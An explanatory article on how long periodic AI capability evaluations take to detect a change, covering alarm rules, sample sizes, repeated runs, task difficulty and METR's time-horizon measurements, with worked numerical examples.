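# Estimating how long periodic evaluations take to detect a change in AI capability

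## What is a detection delay, and what is it made of?

The *detection delay* is the time from a change in an AI system's capability to the first alarm that the change causes. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing organisations measure capability by giving a system tasks and counting how many it solves. They test at intervals because tasks, computing time and expert graders cost money, so a system can change between tests. A small test can also fail to show a change that has already happened. Statisticians have long studied detection delay in other fields. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys uses from factory quality control to power networks and epidemics. Work on AI systems is recent. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents an early model that estimates how long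 the crossing of a danger threshold goes undetected and how likely evaluators are to miss it altogether.

A made-up example shows how a detection delay builds up. An evaluator tests an AI system on 25 tasks every quarter. The system's true success rate on such tasks is 30% until 10 February, when its developer swaps in a better model and the rate rises to 45%. On 10 April, the system solves 10 of the 25 tasks, which the evaluator attributes to luck. On 10 July, it solves 13. The evaluator reads the records of the attempts, concludes on 31 July that the system has improved, and publishes the finding on 10 September.

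The report is published 212 days after the change. The evaluator spent 59 of those days waiting for the April round, another 91 waiting for the successful round because the April results looked ordinary, 21 on analysis and 41 on reporting. By the definition above, the detection delay is 171 days, because the alarm comes on 31 July. Anyone who relies on the published report waits 212 days. Simulations tend to treat analysis as instantaneous, so they measure the delay only up to the day of the successful round, which here gives 150 days. Readers comparing two estimates should check which end point each one uses.

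### The basic terms

The evaluator draws each round's tasks from a collection called the *task suite*. A *run* is one attempt by the system at one task. The *success rate* is the probability that the system solves a task, or the average of that probability over a set of tasks. The evaluator can't observe this rate directly, only a count of successes, such as 10 out of 25, which varies by chance even when the system stays the same.

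Hence the need for an *alarm rule*, which fixes in advance the results that count as evidence of a change. Suppose the evaluator in the example raises an alarm whenever the system solves 12 or more tasks. If the success rate is still 30%, luck alone produces such a score in about 4% of rounds. That is a *false alarm*. If the rate has risen to 45%, the score reaches 12 in about 46% of rounds. This is the *detection probability*, which statisticians call power. So the April miss was no freak event; with 25 tasks, a miss is slightly more likely than a catch. (These figures assume one run per task, a fresh random draw of tasks each time, and an evaluator who already knows the old rate of 30%.)

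Lowering the bar to 11 tasks raises the detection probability to about 62%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to nearly 10% of rounds, or roughly one false alarm every two and a half years of quarterly testing instead of one every five or six. Every choice of bar involves this trade-off. Xie and colleagues illustrate it with a stream of measurements whose average shifts very slightly after the 500th. With a high bar, their procedure detects the shift 60 measurements late. With a bar half as high, it would react sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at the 112th measurement. They add that a delay of 60 measurements is two months if one arrives each day and one second if 60 arrive each second. AI evaluations are at the slow end of that range, and their measurements arrive in batches.

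Judging a detection rule by both its false alarms and its delay goes back to the statistician E. S. Page, who in 1954 measured the mean time until a false alarm and the mean time to detect a real change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the field, calls rules "trigger-happy" when they gain speed by allowing too many false alarms.

### What counts as a change

A *threshold crossing* happens when a capability reaches a level fixed in advance. Developers set such levels in their safety policies, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists identifying them as a core component of these policies. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. To detect a crossing, the evaluator needs a good estimate of the system's level at one moment and convincing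 evidence that test scores reflect the capability described in the policy. Earlier results help but are not essential. A system can cross a threshold through slow, steady improvement, with nothing unusual in its earlier results.

A *jump in level* is a rise from one state to another, like the move from 30% to 45%, whether or not it crosses a threshold. To detect one, the evaluator needs comparable measurements from before and after, and comparability is easy to lose. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) followed an AI agent that conducts live job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that human reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined, the raw trend went flat, although scores adjusted for reviewer showed that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations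 over the period. A change of grader can therefore hide a real jump, and could also produce a false one.

A *change in the rate of progress* is even harder to detect, because the evaluator must estimate the slope both before and after the change. Each slope takes at least two measurements, and in practice several. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a line with one bend to the scores of successive models and compares the slopes on either side. The date of the bend is also estimated from the same scores.

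Developers have made commitments that depend on such changes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the rate of progress that plausibly comes from automated research. OpenAI's refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The paper proposes a common floor of progress at five times the baseline trend for at least three months.

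Their test case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in April 2026. On an index that combines many benchmarks, it scored 16 points above a model that Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline trend of 16. Measured against a more recent predecessor, only 61 days older, the ratio is 3.3. Both ratios are well short of five, so the verdict is the same either way. But changing the starting point raised the ratio by nearly a quarter, and the three-month condition exists partly to keep evaluators from reading too much into short gaps.

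### Where the time goes

The wait for the next round depends on when the change falls within the evaluation interval. If the change is equally likely on any day, the wait averages half the interval. Testing at every new release helps avoid this wait where releases are the only source of change, but they may not be. In Zhang and Esposito's data, the agent's measured reliability changed noticeably between the dates when engineers deployed new code, and the company that supplies an underlying model can alter the model without renaming it.

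The length of a detection delay also depends on when it is taken to start. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date a model from the day it became available inside the company, but that date is often secret, so they accept the release date as a substitute. Using the release date makes the delay look shorter because it leaves out any time the developer's staff spent with the more capable system before release. They also point out that a company could postpone a release to keep its measured rate of progress below the threshold.

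Each round that misses the change adds a whole interval to the delay, which is about three months in the example. With a detection probability of 46%, the evaluator will miss twice in a row almost 30% of the time. That figure treats the rounds as independent, which is optimistic if the evaluator reuses the same tasks. Bova and colleagues assume that a test result persists for as long as the tests stay the same, so an evaluator who repeats an unchanged suite learns nothing new about the dangers it already covered. Under their assumption, new information comes only from harder tests that the system has since become able to pass. Real suites probably fall somewhere between these two assumptions, since AI systems often solve a task on one run and fail it on the next.

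Analysis takes days or weeks. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of developers' practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, puts automated comparisons with earlier models at a few days. Closer tests of whether a model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks, including technical analysis and expert review, and longer if the first findings are worrying. For the job-interview agent, reviewers signed off half of a batch about a week after the interviews. Because of this delay, Zhang and Esposito track both the interview date, to establish what state the agent was in, and the sign-off date, to establish when anyone could have known.

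Making this stage as short as possible would be a mistake. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, and shorter windows leave evaluators little time to draw out a model's best performance or repeat tests. Rushing a round might save two weeks, but if it causes the evaluator to miss the change, it adds three months to the delay.

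Reporting comes last, and its length depends on contracts, reviews and publication habits more than on statistics.

### Why the delay is a distribution, and how to simulate it

The same schedule and the same change can produce very different delays, because the date of the change, the selection of tasks and the outcome of each run all vary by chance. If the developer in the example had changed the model on 9 April, the first wait would have been one day. The evaluator would have raised the alarm three months sooner if the April draw had contained two more tasks that the system could solve.

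In the 25-task example, the spread of delays follows from the detection probability. If the change is equally likely to happen on any day and the delay is counted to the day of the successful round, half of all delays are shorter than about three and a half months. One in ten exceeds eleven months, and about 9% exceed a year. The evaluator in the story, whose delay was 150 days, was only somewhat unlucky.

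Direct calculation stops being practical once tasks differ in difficulty, the system keeps improving between rounds, or the alarm rule combines several rounds. Researchers then turn to *Monte Carlo simulation*, which means generating many random histories by computer and counting what happens in them. For a detection delay the recipe is roughly this:

1. Fix the assumptions: the success rate before and after the change, the evaluation interval, the number of tasks and runs per round, and the alarm rule.
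2. Draw a date for the change at random.
3. Move to the next round. Draw its tasks and decide each run by a weighted coin toss, with the weight set to the system's probability of solving that task on that date.
4. Apply the alarm rule. If it gives an alarm, record the time since the change. If not, go on to the next round.
5. If the study period ends without an alarm, record the change as undetected.
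6. Repeat from the second step, several thousand times, and look at the whole collection of delays.

The simulation needs a separate batch of histories with no change to measure the false alarm rate. Without that rate, any rule can be made to look fast by setting it to raise alarms more easily.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses a variant in which the system improves steadily, so the date it crosses the threshold is set by the trend rather than drawn at random. Every three months from 2025 to 2030, the program draws tasks, simulates an attempt at each, and compares the resulting capability estimate with the threshold. Bova reports the median extra time before detection, counting only the histories in which detection happens.

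Any figure for the delay should be reported with the undetected share, meaning the proportion of simulated changes that never lead to an alarm within the study period, because the delay can fall when more changes are missed. In one illustration by Bova and colleagues, the expected delay is 1.5 time steps and the chance of never detecting the crossing is just under 10%. When they weaken the testing of more severe dangers, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%, but the expected delay falls to 1.27 steps because many of the slow detections have become missed ones. Their model also rules out false alarms to keep the mathematics manageable, so it does not penalize a rule that raises alarms too readily.

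### Who needs the estimate

An estimated delay is useful to people who can act on it. Zhang and Esposito prove a version of this for a firm that monitors its own AI agent. They show that if the firm has decided on its repairs in advance, or cannot make any, evaluation does not reduce its expected losses, and the firm loses the money it spent on testing.

Developers use the results of capability tests to decide whether to release a model, restrict access to it, add safeguards or continue training. Some already make decisions that assume a delay in detection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes Google DeepMind on "alert thresholds", which the company sets below the critical level to warn it if a model might reach that level before the next assessment. The company may test more often if progress reduces this safety buffer.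 The reviewers gave it only 10% for evaluation frequency, because the policy does not describe the buffer or what determines how often the tests run. An estimate of the detection delay would help to specify the buffer. For example, if a capability doubles every four months and detection can take eight months, the buffer has to leave room for two doublings.

Evaluators have to choose the number of tasks, the interval between evaluations and the alarm rule, usually on a fixed budget. Governments decide how much testing to pay for and how much time developers must give outside evaluators. Bova expects simulations of this kind to help show where funding falls short. Some governments may also want rules that apply only once a system has crossed a danger threshold. In practice, such a rule takes effect only when somebody detects the crossing.

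## How many tasks and repeated runs does one evaluation need?

An evaluator needs about 65 fresh tasks in a single round, with one run on each, to detect the rise in success rate from 30% to 45% four times out of five. A rise half as large, to 37.5%, requires about 240 tasks, and a rise of two points requires more than 3,000. These figures assume that the evaluator knows the old success rate exactly and accepts a false alarm in at most 5% of rounds. Repeated runs on the same tasks can compensate for having fewer tasks, but only up to a limit.

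### The sampling error of a success rate

Score each run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and call the true success rate p. A run then lands 1 − p above the rate with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance from the rate, which statisticians call the *variance*, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

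standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a success rate of 30% and 25 tasks, the standard error is √(0.21/25) = 0.092, or 9.2 percentage points. With 100 tasks it is 4.6 points. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks, so small changes take many tasks to detect. The April result in the example, 10 successes out of 25, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 59%, and both the old rate and the new one are well inside it.

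The formula is old, but language model developers were slow to use it. Most published results on question-and-answer tests still had no error bars when Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended reporting the standard error beside every score.

### Calculating the detection probability

When there are few tasks, calculating exact probabilities is safer than relying on the standard error. The chance of exactly x successes in n independent runs, each with success probability p, is C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x tasks out of n. The bar of 12 and the 46% detection probability in the earlier 25-task example come from two steps.

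1. Set the bar using the old rate of 30%. The chance of exactly 12 successes is 2.7%, of 13 it is 1.1%, of 14 it is 0.4%, and of 15 or more it is 0.2%. These add up to 4.4%, which is within the 5% limit. Including 11 successes would add another 5.4% and break the limit.
2. Keep the bar at 12 and switch to the new rate of 45%. The same four chances are now 15.1%, 12.4%, 8.7% and 9.6%. They add up to about 46%.

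The same steps give the figures for larger rounds:

| Tasks in the round | Alarm at | False alarm probability | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 or more | 4.4% | 46% |
| 50 | 21 or more | 4.8% | 71% |
| 100 | 39 or more | 3.4% | 90% |

Because successes come in whole numbers, the false alarm probability can't be set to exactly 5%. With 100 tasks, lowering the threshold to 38 successes would raise the detection probability to 93%, but the false alarm probability would be 5.3%, slightly over the limit. An evaluator who uses a year's 100 tasks in one round has a 90% chance of detecting the change, but has no tasks left for the rest of the year.

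The table overstates the chance of detection because it assumes the evaluator knows the old rate exactly, which nobody does. If the only evidence about that rate is one earlier round of the same size, on different tasks, both rounds contribute sampling error, and the detection probability falls to about 71% with 100 tasks per round and about 29% with 25. A long record of earlier rounds, taken while the system was stable, raises these probabilities back towards those in the table. The calculation also treats all tasks alike, although tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the system provide almost no information about a change.

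### Variance between tasks and variance between runs

Some tasks are easy for a system and others are nearly impossible, so each task has its own success probability, p. The variance of a single run therefore has two parts. The *between-task variance* is the variance of these probabilities across tasks. The *within-task variance* is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, and it arises because a system can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The two parts add up to p(1 − p) calculated with the average success probability, so the table above holds however the variance is split between them, as long as the tasks are fresh and each is run once.

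With k runs on each of n tasks, the variance of the measured success rate is

(between-task variance) / n + (within-task variance) / (nk).

Adding tasks reduces both the error from differences between tasks and the error from variation between runs of the same task, while adding runs reduces only the second. If the system either always solves a task or never does, results don't vary between runs, and repeating them wastes money. If every task has the same 30% chance of success, differences between tasks add no error, and four runs on 25 tasks are as informative as one run on 100. Real suites lie between these extremes.

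The share of the variance that lies between tasks equals the correlation between two runs of the same task, so evaluators can measure it. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents doing office work in simulated workspaces, the correlation was 0.48. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found a median of 0.74 on programming problems. Here is the standard error in percentage points for a true rate of 30%, under each of these values:

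| Design | Total runs | Correlation 0.48 | Correlation 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tasks, 1 run each | 25 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 25 tasks, 4 runs each | 100 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| 25 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 50 tasks, 2 runs each | 100 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

In both columns, 50 tasks with two runs each beat 25 tasks with unlimited runs.

Zhou and colleagues measured this limit by running 16 language models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, using two versions of the prompt. For the median model, no number of repeated runs could have narrowed the confidence interval by more than 14%. For the model that benefited most, the limit was 23%. Repetition helped so little because, on about 80% of the problems, a model either passed or failed all five times. Miller gave a more favourable example, in which the chance of passing a task is spread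 evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. In that case, unlimited runs would remove two thirds of the variance and narrow the interval by 42%.

These measurements come from models that wrote one program per attempt, at a setting that keeps their output fairly predictable. Agents that work through many steps have more opportunities to go wrong, and the lower correlation in ClawsBench is consistent with this. But agents often get the same result on every run too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent succeeded every time or failed every time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

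Zhao also points out that the formula assumes repeated runs of a given task have independent outcomes, but runs launched together share infrastructure and could fail together. Zhao found no clear sign of this in METR's data, but the check would have detected an extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time.

Counting repeated runs as separate tasks makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the evaluator runs 25 tasks four times each and applies the bar of 39 from the first table to the 100 results. With a correlation of 0.74, the false alarm probability is roughly 15%, not the 3.4% given in the table. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling runs this way made their confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of models were too close to call. In *Evaluating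 Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which used 15 tasks with five runs each, pooling made the intervals too narrow by a factor of about 1.5.

The value of repeated runs also depends on the relative cost of tasks and runs. If a run costs the same on a new task as on an old one, the best design is always one run on as many tasks as possible. But somebody has to write and check each new task. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, on their benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile once a new task costs more than about 3.5 runs, and that five runs per task are optimal when it costs about 88 runs. For agents working on long tasks, a single run can also be expensive, which favors fewer repeats. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs per task, mainly because an evaluator who runs each task only once can't tell how much of the variance is within tasks. *Engineering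 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests estimating the variance from a pilot and then adding a margin, since the pilot estimate is itself uncertain.

### Run-to-run spread in coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of within-task variance in agents, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent has to resolve, with automated tests to check the result. They tested three openly available models, each with two *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model use tools. They ran each of these six combinations at two *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Each of the 12 resulting configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

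The same configuration's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst pass. The standard deviation of the ten scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly, never reduced the spread and increased it in four of the six combinations. Bjarnason and colleagues trace this to small numerical differences in how the computers process the model, which change a word early on and lead the agent to take different steps afterward. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one began to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first run failed and the second succeeded.

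From the spread they calculate how many passes it takes to tell two agents apart:

n ≥ 2 · ( (1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ )².

Here σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ is the true difference between the agents. The value 1.96 sets the false alarm probability at 5%, counting errors in both directions, and 0.84 sets the detection probability at 80%. With σ at 1.5 points, a two-point gain requires 9 passes per agent and a one-point gain requires 36. Each pass, which the paper calls a run, covers all 500 tasks, so 9 passes are 4,500 attempts per agent and 36 are 18,000. A one-point gain requires 8 passes at the lowest σ observed in the paper and 51 at the highest. A ten-point gain usually shows in a single pass.

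All ten passes used the same 500 tasks, so the spread contains only within-task variance, and that is all that further passes can reduce. Averaging 36 passes brings the 1.5 points down to 0.25. The between-task variance stays where it was, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of its size. One configuration averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Its total variance per run is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226, and its within-task variance is 500 × 0.015² = 0.113, which leaves about half for the differences between tasks. Drawing another 500 tasks of the same kind would therefore typically shift its score by about 1.5 points, however many passes the evaluator averages. (Ten passes give only a loose estimate of the standard deviation, so the true share could be a good deal higher or lower.)

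Thirty-six passes can thus establish that one agent is a point better than another on these 500 tasks. Showing that it is better at resolving software issues in general requires more tasks. For this reason, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects to error bars based only on the spread between runs. He accepts them when the goal is to measure performance on the specific questions, as in a driving test whose questions are public.

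Scores vary much more between runs when the suite is small. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks becomes 6.7 points on 25 tasks, so an unchanged system's score would typically vary by nearly two tasks between runs of the same small suite.

### Related tasks

The formulas so far treat tasks as independent draws. Tasks often come in groups, such as several questions about one text or several repairs to one program, and a system that fails one member of a group is then more likely to fail the others. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. Divide the number of tasks by

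1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. If the evaluator's 100 tasks come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and they are worth about 53 independent tasks. The detection probability for the rise to 45% would then be close to the 71% for 50 tasks, well short of 90%.

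The effect of grouped tasks on the standard error varies between suites. Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on another. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that build and modify video games, 84 tasks share 11 game files. Results within a file were practically uncorrelated, and allowing for the grouping widened the standard errors by 6% on average. An evaluator can measure the effect by estimating the standard error twice, once by resampling individual tasks and once by resampling whole groups.

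### Comparing results on the same tasks

So far the evaluator has drawn new tasks after the change. Running the old and new versions of a system on the same tasks makes the comparison fairer, because an unusually hard draw is equally hard for both. With k runs per version, the variance of the measured gain is

( variance of the gain across tasks + the two within-task variances / k ) / n.

The first term now includes only how much the system's gain varies across tasks, not how much the tasks vary in difficulty. It would be zero if the system gained 15 points on every task.

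Repeated runs help more when two models are compared on the same tasks. Wang compared over 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that, with one run per task, the within-task variance of a paired comparison is usually larger than the between-task variance. On a programming test with 164 questions, he estimates that the smallest significant difference is 11 points when the two models' scores are treated as separate samples. Pairing the questions reduces it to 8 points, and also averaging repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4. This is consistent with the small benefit that Zhou and colleagues found, because their 14% and 23% are for a single model's score, which still includes all the variation in task difficulty.

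Averaging over repeated runs helps paired comparisons only up to a point too. OpenGameEval gave each of 13 models 16 attempts at every task and compared the models in pairs. For the median pair, the smallest true gap that the test would detect 80% of the time was still 9.2 points. With 16 attempts, randomness between runs can account for at most about a third of the remaining variance. The rest comes from different models being good at different tasks. Two versions of one system probably resemble each other more than two rival models do, so a paired comparison between them should detect smaller gaps, unless the developer has replaced the underlying model.

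When each version gets only one run per task, only the tasks whose outcome changed provide evidence of a difference. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates how many changes are needed. If all m changes favour the new version, the two-sided probability of that happening by chance is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which first falls below 5% at six changes. With n tasks, the smallest measured gain that can be significant is therefore 6/n, or 24 percentage points for 25 tasks and 6 points for 100. Agents also tend to fail some tasks that their rivals solve, which raises the required gain. For 48 SWE-bench tasks, the minimum is 12.5 points, but in simulations based on the observed disagreements, an 80% chance of detection required a gap of 20.7 points. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) applies the same test to a suite of 60 tasks, where it would detect a true five-point improvement about 8% of the time.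 Reaching 80% would take 157 tasks.

Pairing makes each task more informative, so an evaluator might be able to stop partway through a suite. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to see how early. The partial test had to agree with the full one on which of two agents was better, with at most 5% errors in each direction and at most a quarter of the comparisons left undecided. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, 15% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified required 90%, or 450 tasks. On a related set, SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was too few because too many pairs remained undecided. The required share for SWE-bench Lite fell when the test only had to determine whether one agent led by at least five or ten points.

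In the running example, an alarm needs evidence only of a rise, so five changes, all in the right direction, are enough. Suppose the new version solves everything the old one did, plus another 15% of the tasks. With 25 tasks, the evaluator sees five or more changes only 32% of the time, but with 100 tasks an alarm is almost certain. A more realistic case, given how much agents vary between runs, is that the new version gains 25% of the tasks and loses 10%. With 100 tasks, the evaluator then detects the rise roughly 80% of the time, compared with 71% when the two rounds use different tasks.

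## How does task difficulty decide which changes can be seen?

An improvement that raises a system's success rate from 30% to 45% on fairly hard tasks raises it only from 95% to 97% on easy ones. With 100 tasks, an evaluator would detect the first rise about 90% of the time and the second about 25% of the time, although the system has improved by the same amount. Researchers define "the same amount" using a model that puts capability and difficulty on one scale.

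### The logistic model of success

Let C be the system's capability, D the difficulty of a task and α the slope of the success curve. The probability that the system solves the task is

P = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A system whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. As capability rises further, the probability climbs towards 100%, quickly if α is large and slowly if it is small. Rearranging the formula gives

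ln( P / (1 − P) ) = α(C − D).

The left side is the *log odds* of success. If all tasks share the same α, a gain in capability adds the same amount to the log odds on every task. In the running example, the log odds rise from −0.85 (a 30% success rate) to −0.20 (45%), a gain of 0.65. On a task that the system solves 95% of the time, the same gain raises the log odds from 2.94 to 3.59, which is a success rate of 97.3%.

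The model comes from *item response theory*, which statisticians developed for exams. In an exam, C is a pupil's ability and D is the difficulty of a question. Georg Rasch published the version in which all questions share one slope in 1960, and Allan Birnbaum published a version in 1968 that gave each question its own slope. Researchers can't observe C or D directly, so they estimate them together from a table of who solved which questions. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged.

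### How much one task reveals

If x is a run's score, again 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the log of the probability of the observed result is x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P). Its rate of change with C measures how strongly the result favours a slightly higher capability over a slightly lower one. Since P itself changes with C at the rate αP(1 − P), the rate of change works out as

α(x − P).

The *information* that the run carries about C is the variance of this quantity. The variance of x is P(1 − P), as before, so

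information = α²P(1 − P).

A success that was almost certain beforehand barely changes the estimate of capability. Information from independent runs adds up, and the standard error of the estimated capability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

A task that the system solves half the time gives 0.25α² of information about its ability. A task that it solves 95% of the time gives 0.0475α², so the evaluator needs 526 such tasks to match the precision of 100 tasks solved half the time. At a 99% success rate, the evaluator needs about 2,500.

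The number of tasks needed to detect a change also depends on how steeply success falls as difficulty rises, and it is inversely proportional to the square of that slope. If the slope is half as steep, the evaluator needs four times as many tasks. Poor difficulty labels flatten the slope, because a system will then fail many tasks labelled easy and solve many labelled hard.

These formulas describe small changes in capability. For the gain of 0.65 in the example, exact calculations for 100 equally difficult tasks, with the false alarm probability capped at 5%, give the following:

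| Success rate before | Success rate after | Alarm at | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 10 or more | 43% |
| 30% | 45% | 39 or more | 90% |
| 50% | 66% | 59 or more | 93% |
| 80% | 88% | 87 or more | 73% |
| 95% | 97% | 99 or more | 25% |

A task with a 5% success rate is better for detecting a rise in capability than one with a 95% rate. Both are equally informative before the change, but the improvement moves the hard task's success rate towards 50%, where a task is most informative, and the easy task's rate further from it.

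### Floors, ceilings and ageing suites

A suite hits a *ceiling* when the system solves almost everything in it and a *floor* when it solves almost nothing. AI systems improve quickly, so an unchanged suite can go from informative to nearly useless. Suppose the log odds of success rise by 2 a year. A system that solved a task 50% of the time at first would solve it 88% of the time after one year and 98% after two. The task would provide 42% of its original information after one year and 7% after two.

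Spreading the tasks over a wide range of difficulty slows this ageing. If the tasks are evenly spaced along the difficulty scale, starting from trivial ones, the remaining information is proportional to the system's failure rate on the hardest task, 1 − P. When the system solves the hardest tasks half the time, half of the suite's information remains. When it solves them 80% of the time, only a fifth remains, and the standard error is 2.2 times what it was when the system could not yet solve them.

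Tasks that are too hard for current models also hide progress. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If only useful designs are counted, a model that came close scores zero, just like one that produced nonsense, so the next generation could improve a good deal before the count rose.

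### From a success curve to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a scale with interpretable units. They define a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time a skilled human needs for it. A system's capability can then also be expressed as a task length, called the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the time an AI agent takes, which is usually much shorter than a human's on tasks the agent can solve.

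METR calculates the horizon as follows:

1. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. Where no usable time exists, use an expert's estimate.
2. Run the AI agent on each task, typically six to eight times.
3. Find the horizon h and slope β that best fit the results under P = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where t is the human time. This is the logistic model with C = ln h, D = ln t and β in place of α.
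4. Repeat the fit on many random resamples of the tasks and runs to get a confidence interval.

METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so that large families don't dominate the fit.

With β = 1 the model simplifies to P = h / (h + t). A system with a one-hour horizon then solves one-hour tasks half the time, 15-minute tasks 80% of the time and four-hour tasks 20% of the time. (Real slopes differ between models, and METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026, is shallower.)

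These probabilities are averages over tasks of the same length, and success rates on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

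### Horizons at 50%, 80% and 99%

The length of task that a system completes with probability p is

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

With β = 1 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours and the 99% horizon is about seven minutes. An evaluator could locate each horizon by testing on tasks of about that length. By the information formula, locating the 80% horizon takes about 1.6 times as many tasks as locating the 50% horizon, and locating the 99% horizon takes about 25 times as many.

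In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length. This fits a simple calculation, since a system with a true failure rate of 1% would still complete 300 tasks without a failure about 5% of the time. The tasks would also have to be almost free of defects. If 2% of them were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

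The alternative is to extrapolate from the fitted curve, as METR does for its 80% horizons, using the same h and β as for the 50% horizon. But with only two parameters, the top and bottom of the curve can't move separately, so a system that gets better at tasks it solves 20% of the time can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Improvement on short tasks can likewise lower the 50% horizon, and an evaluator tracking only that horizon would mistake the improvement for a decline. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment that changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

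### METR's suite at its limit

In 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum essay from that December, pointed out that only 14 of the 170 tasks in METR's original suite fell in that range. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the next version of the suite had 228 tasks, including 31 that lasted eight hours or more, up from 14. This reduced the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated too.

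Claude Opus 4.6 then came out at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the upper end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and only tasks that a model fails can put an upper limit on its estimated capability. In May 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

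Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer. If a system solves three of the five on a single run each, its true success rate on such tasks could be from about 15% to 95%. If β = 1 and all five count as 16-hour tasks, that range corresponds to a horizon of 3 to nearly 290 hours. Results on shorter tasks help exclude the low end of this range but do little to exclude the high end.

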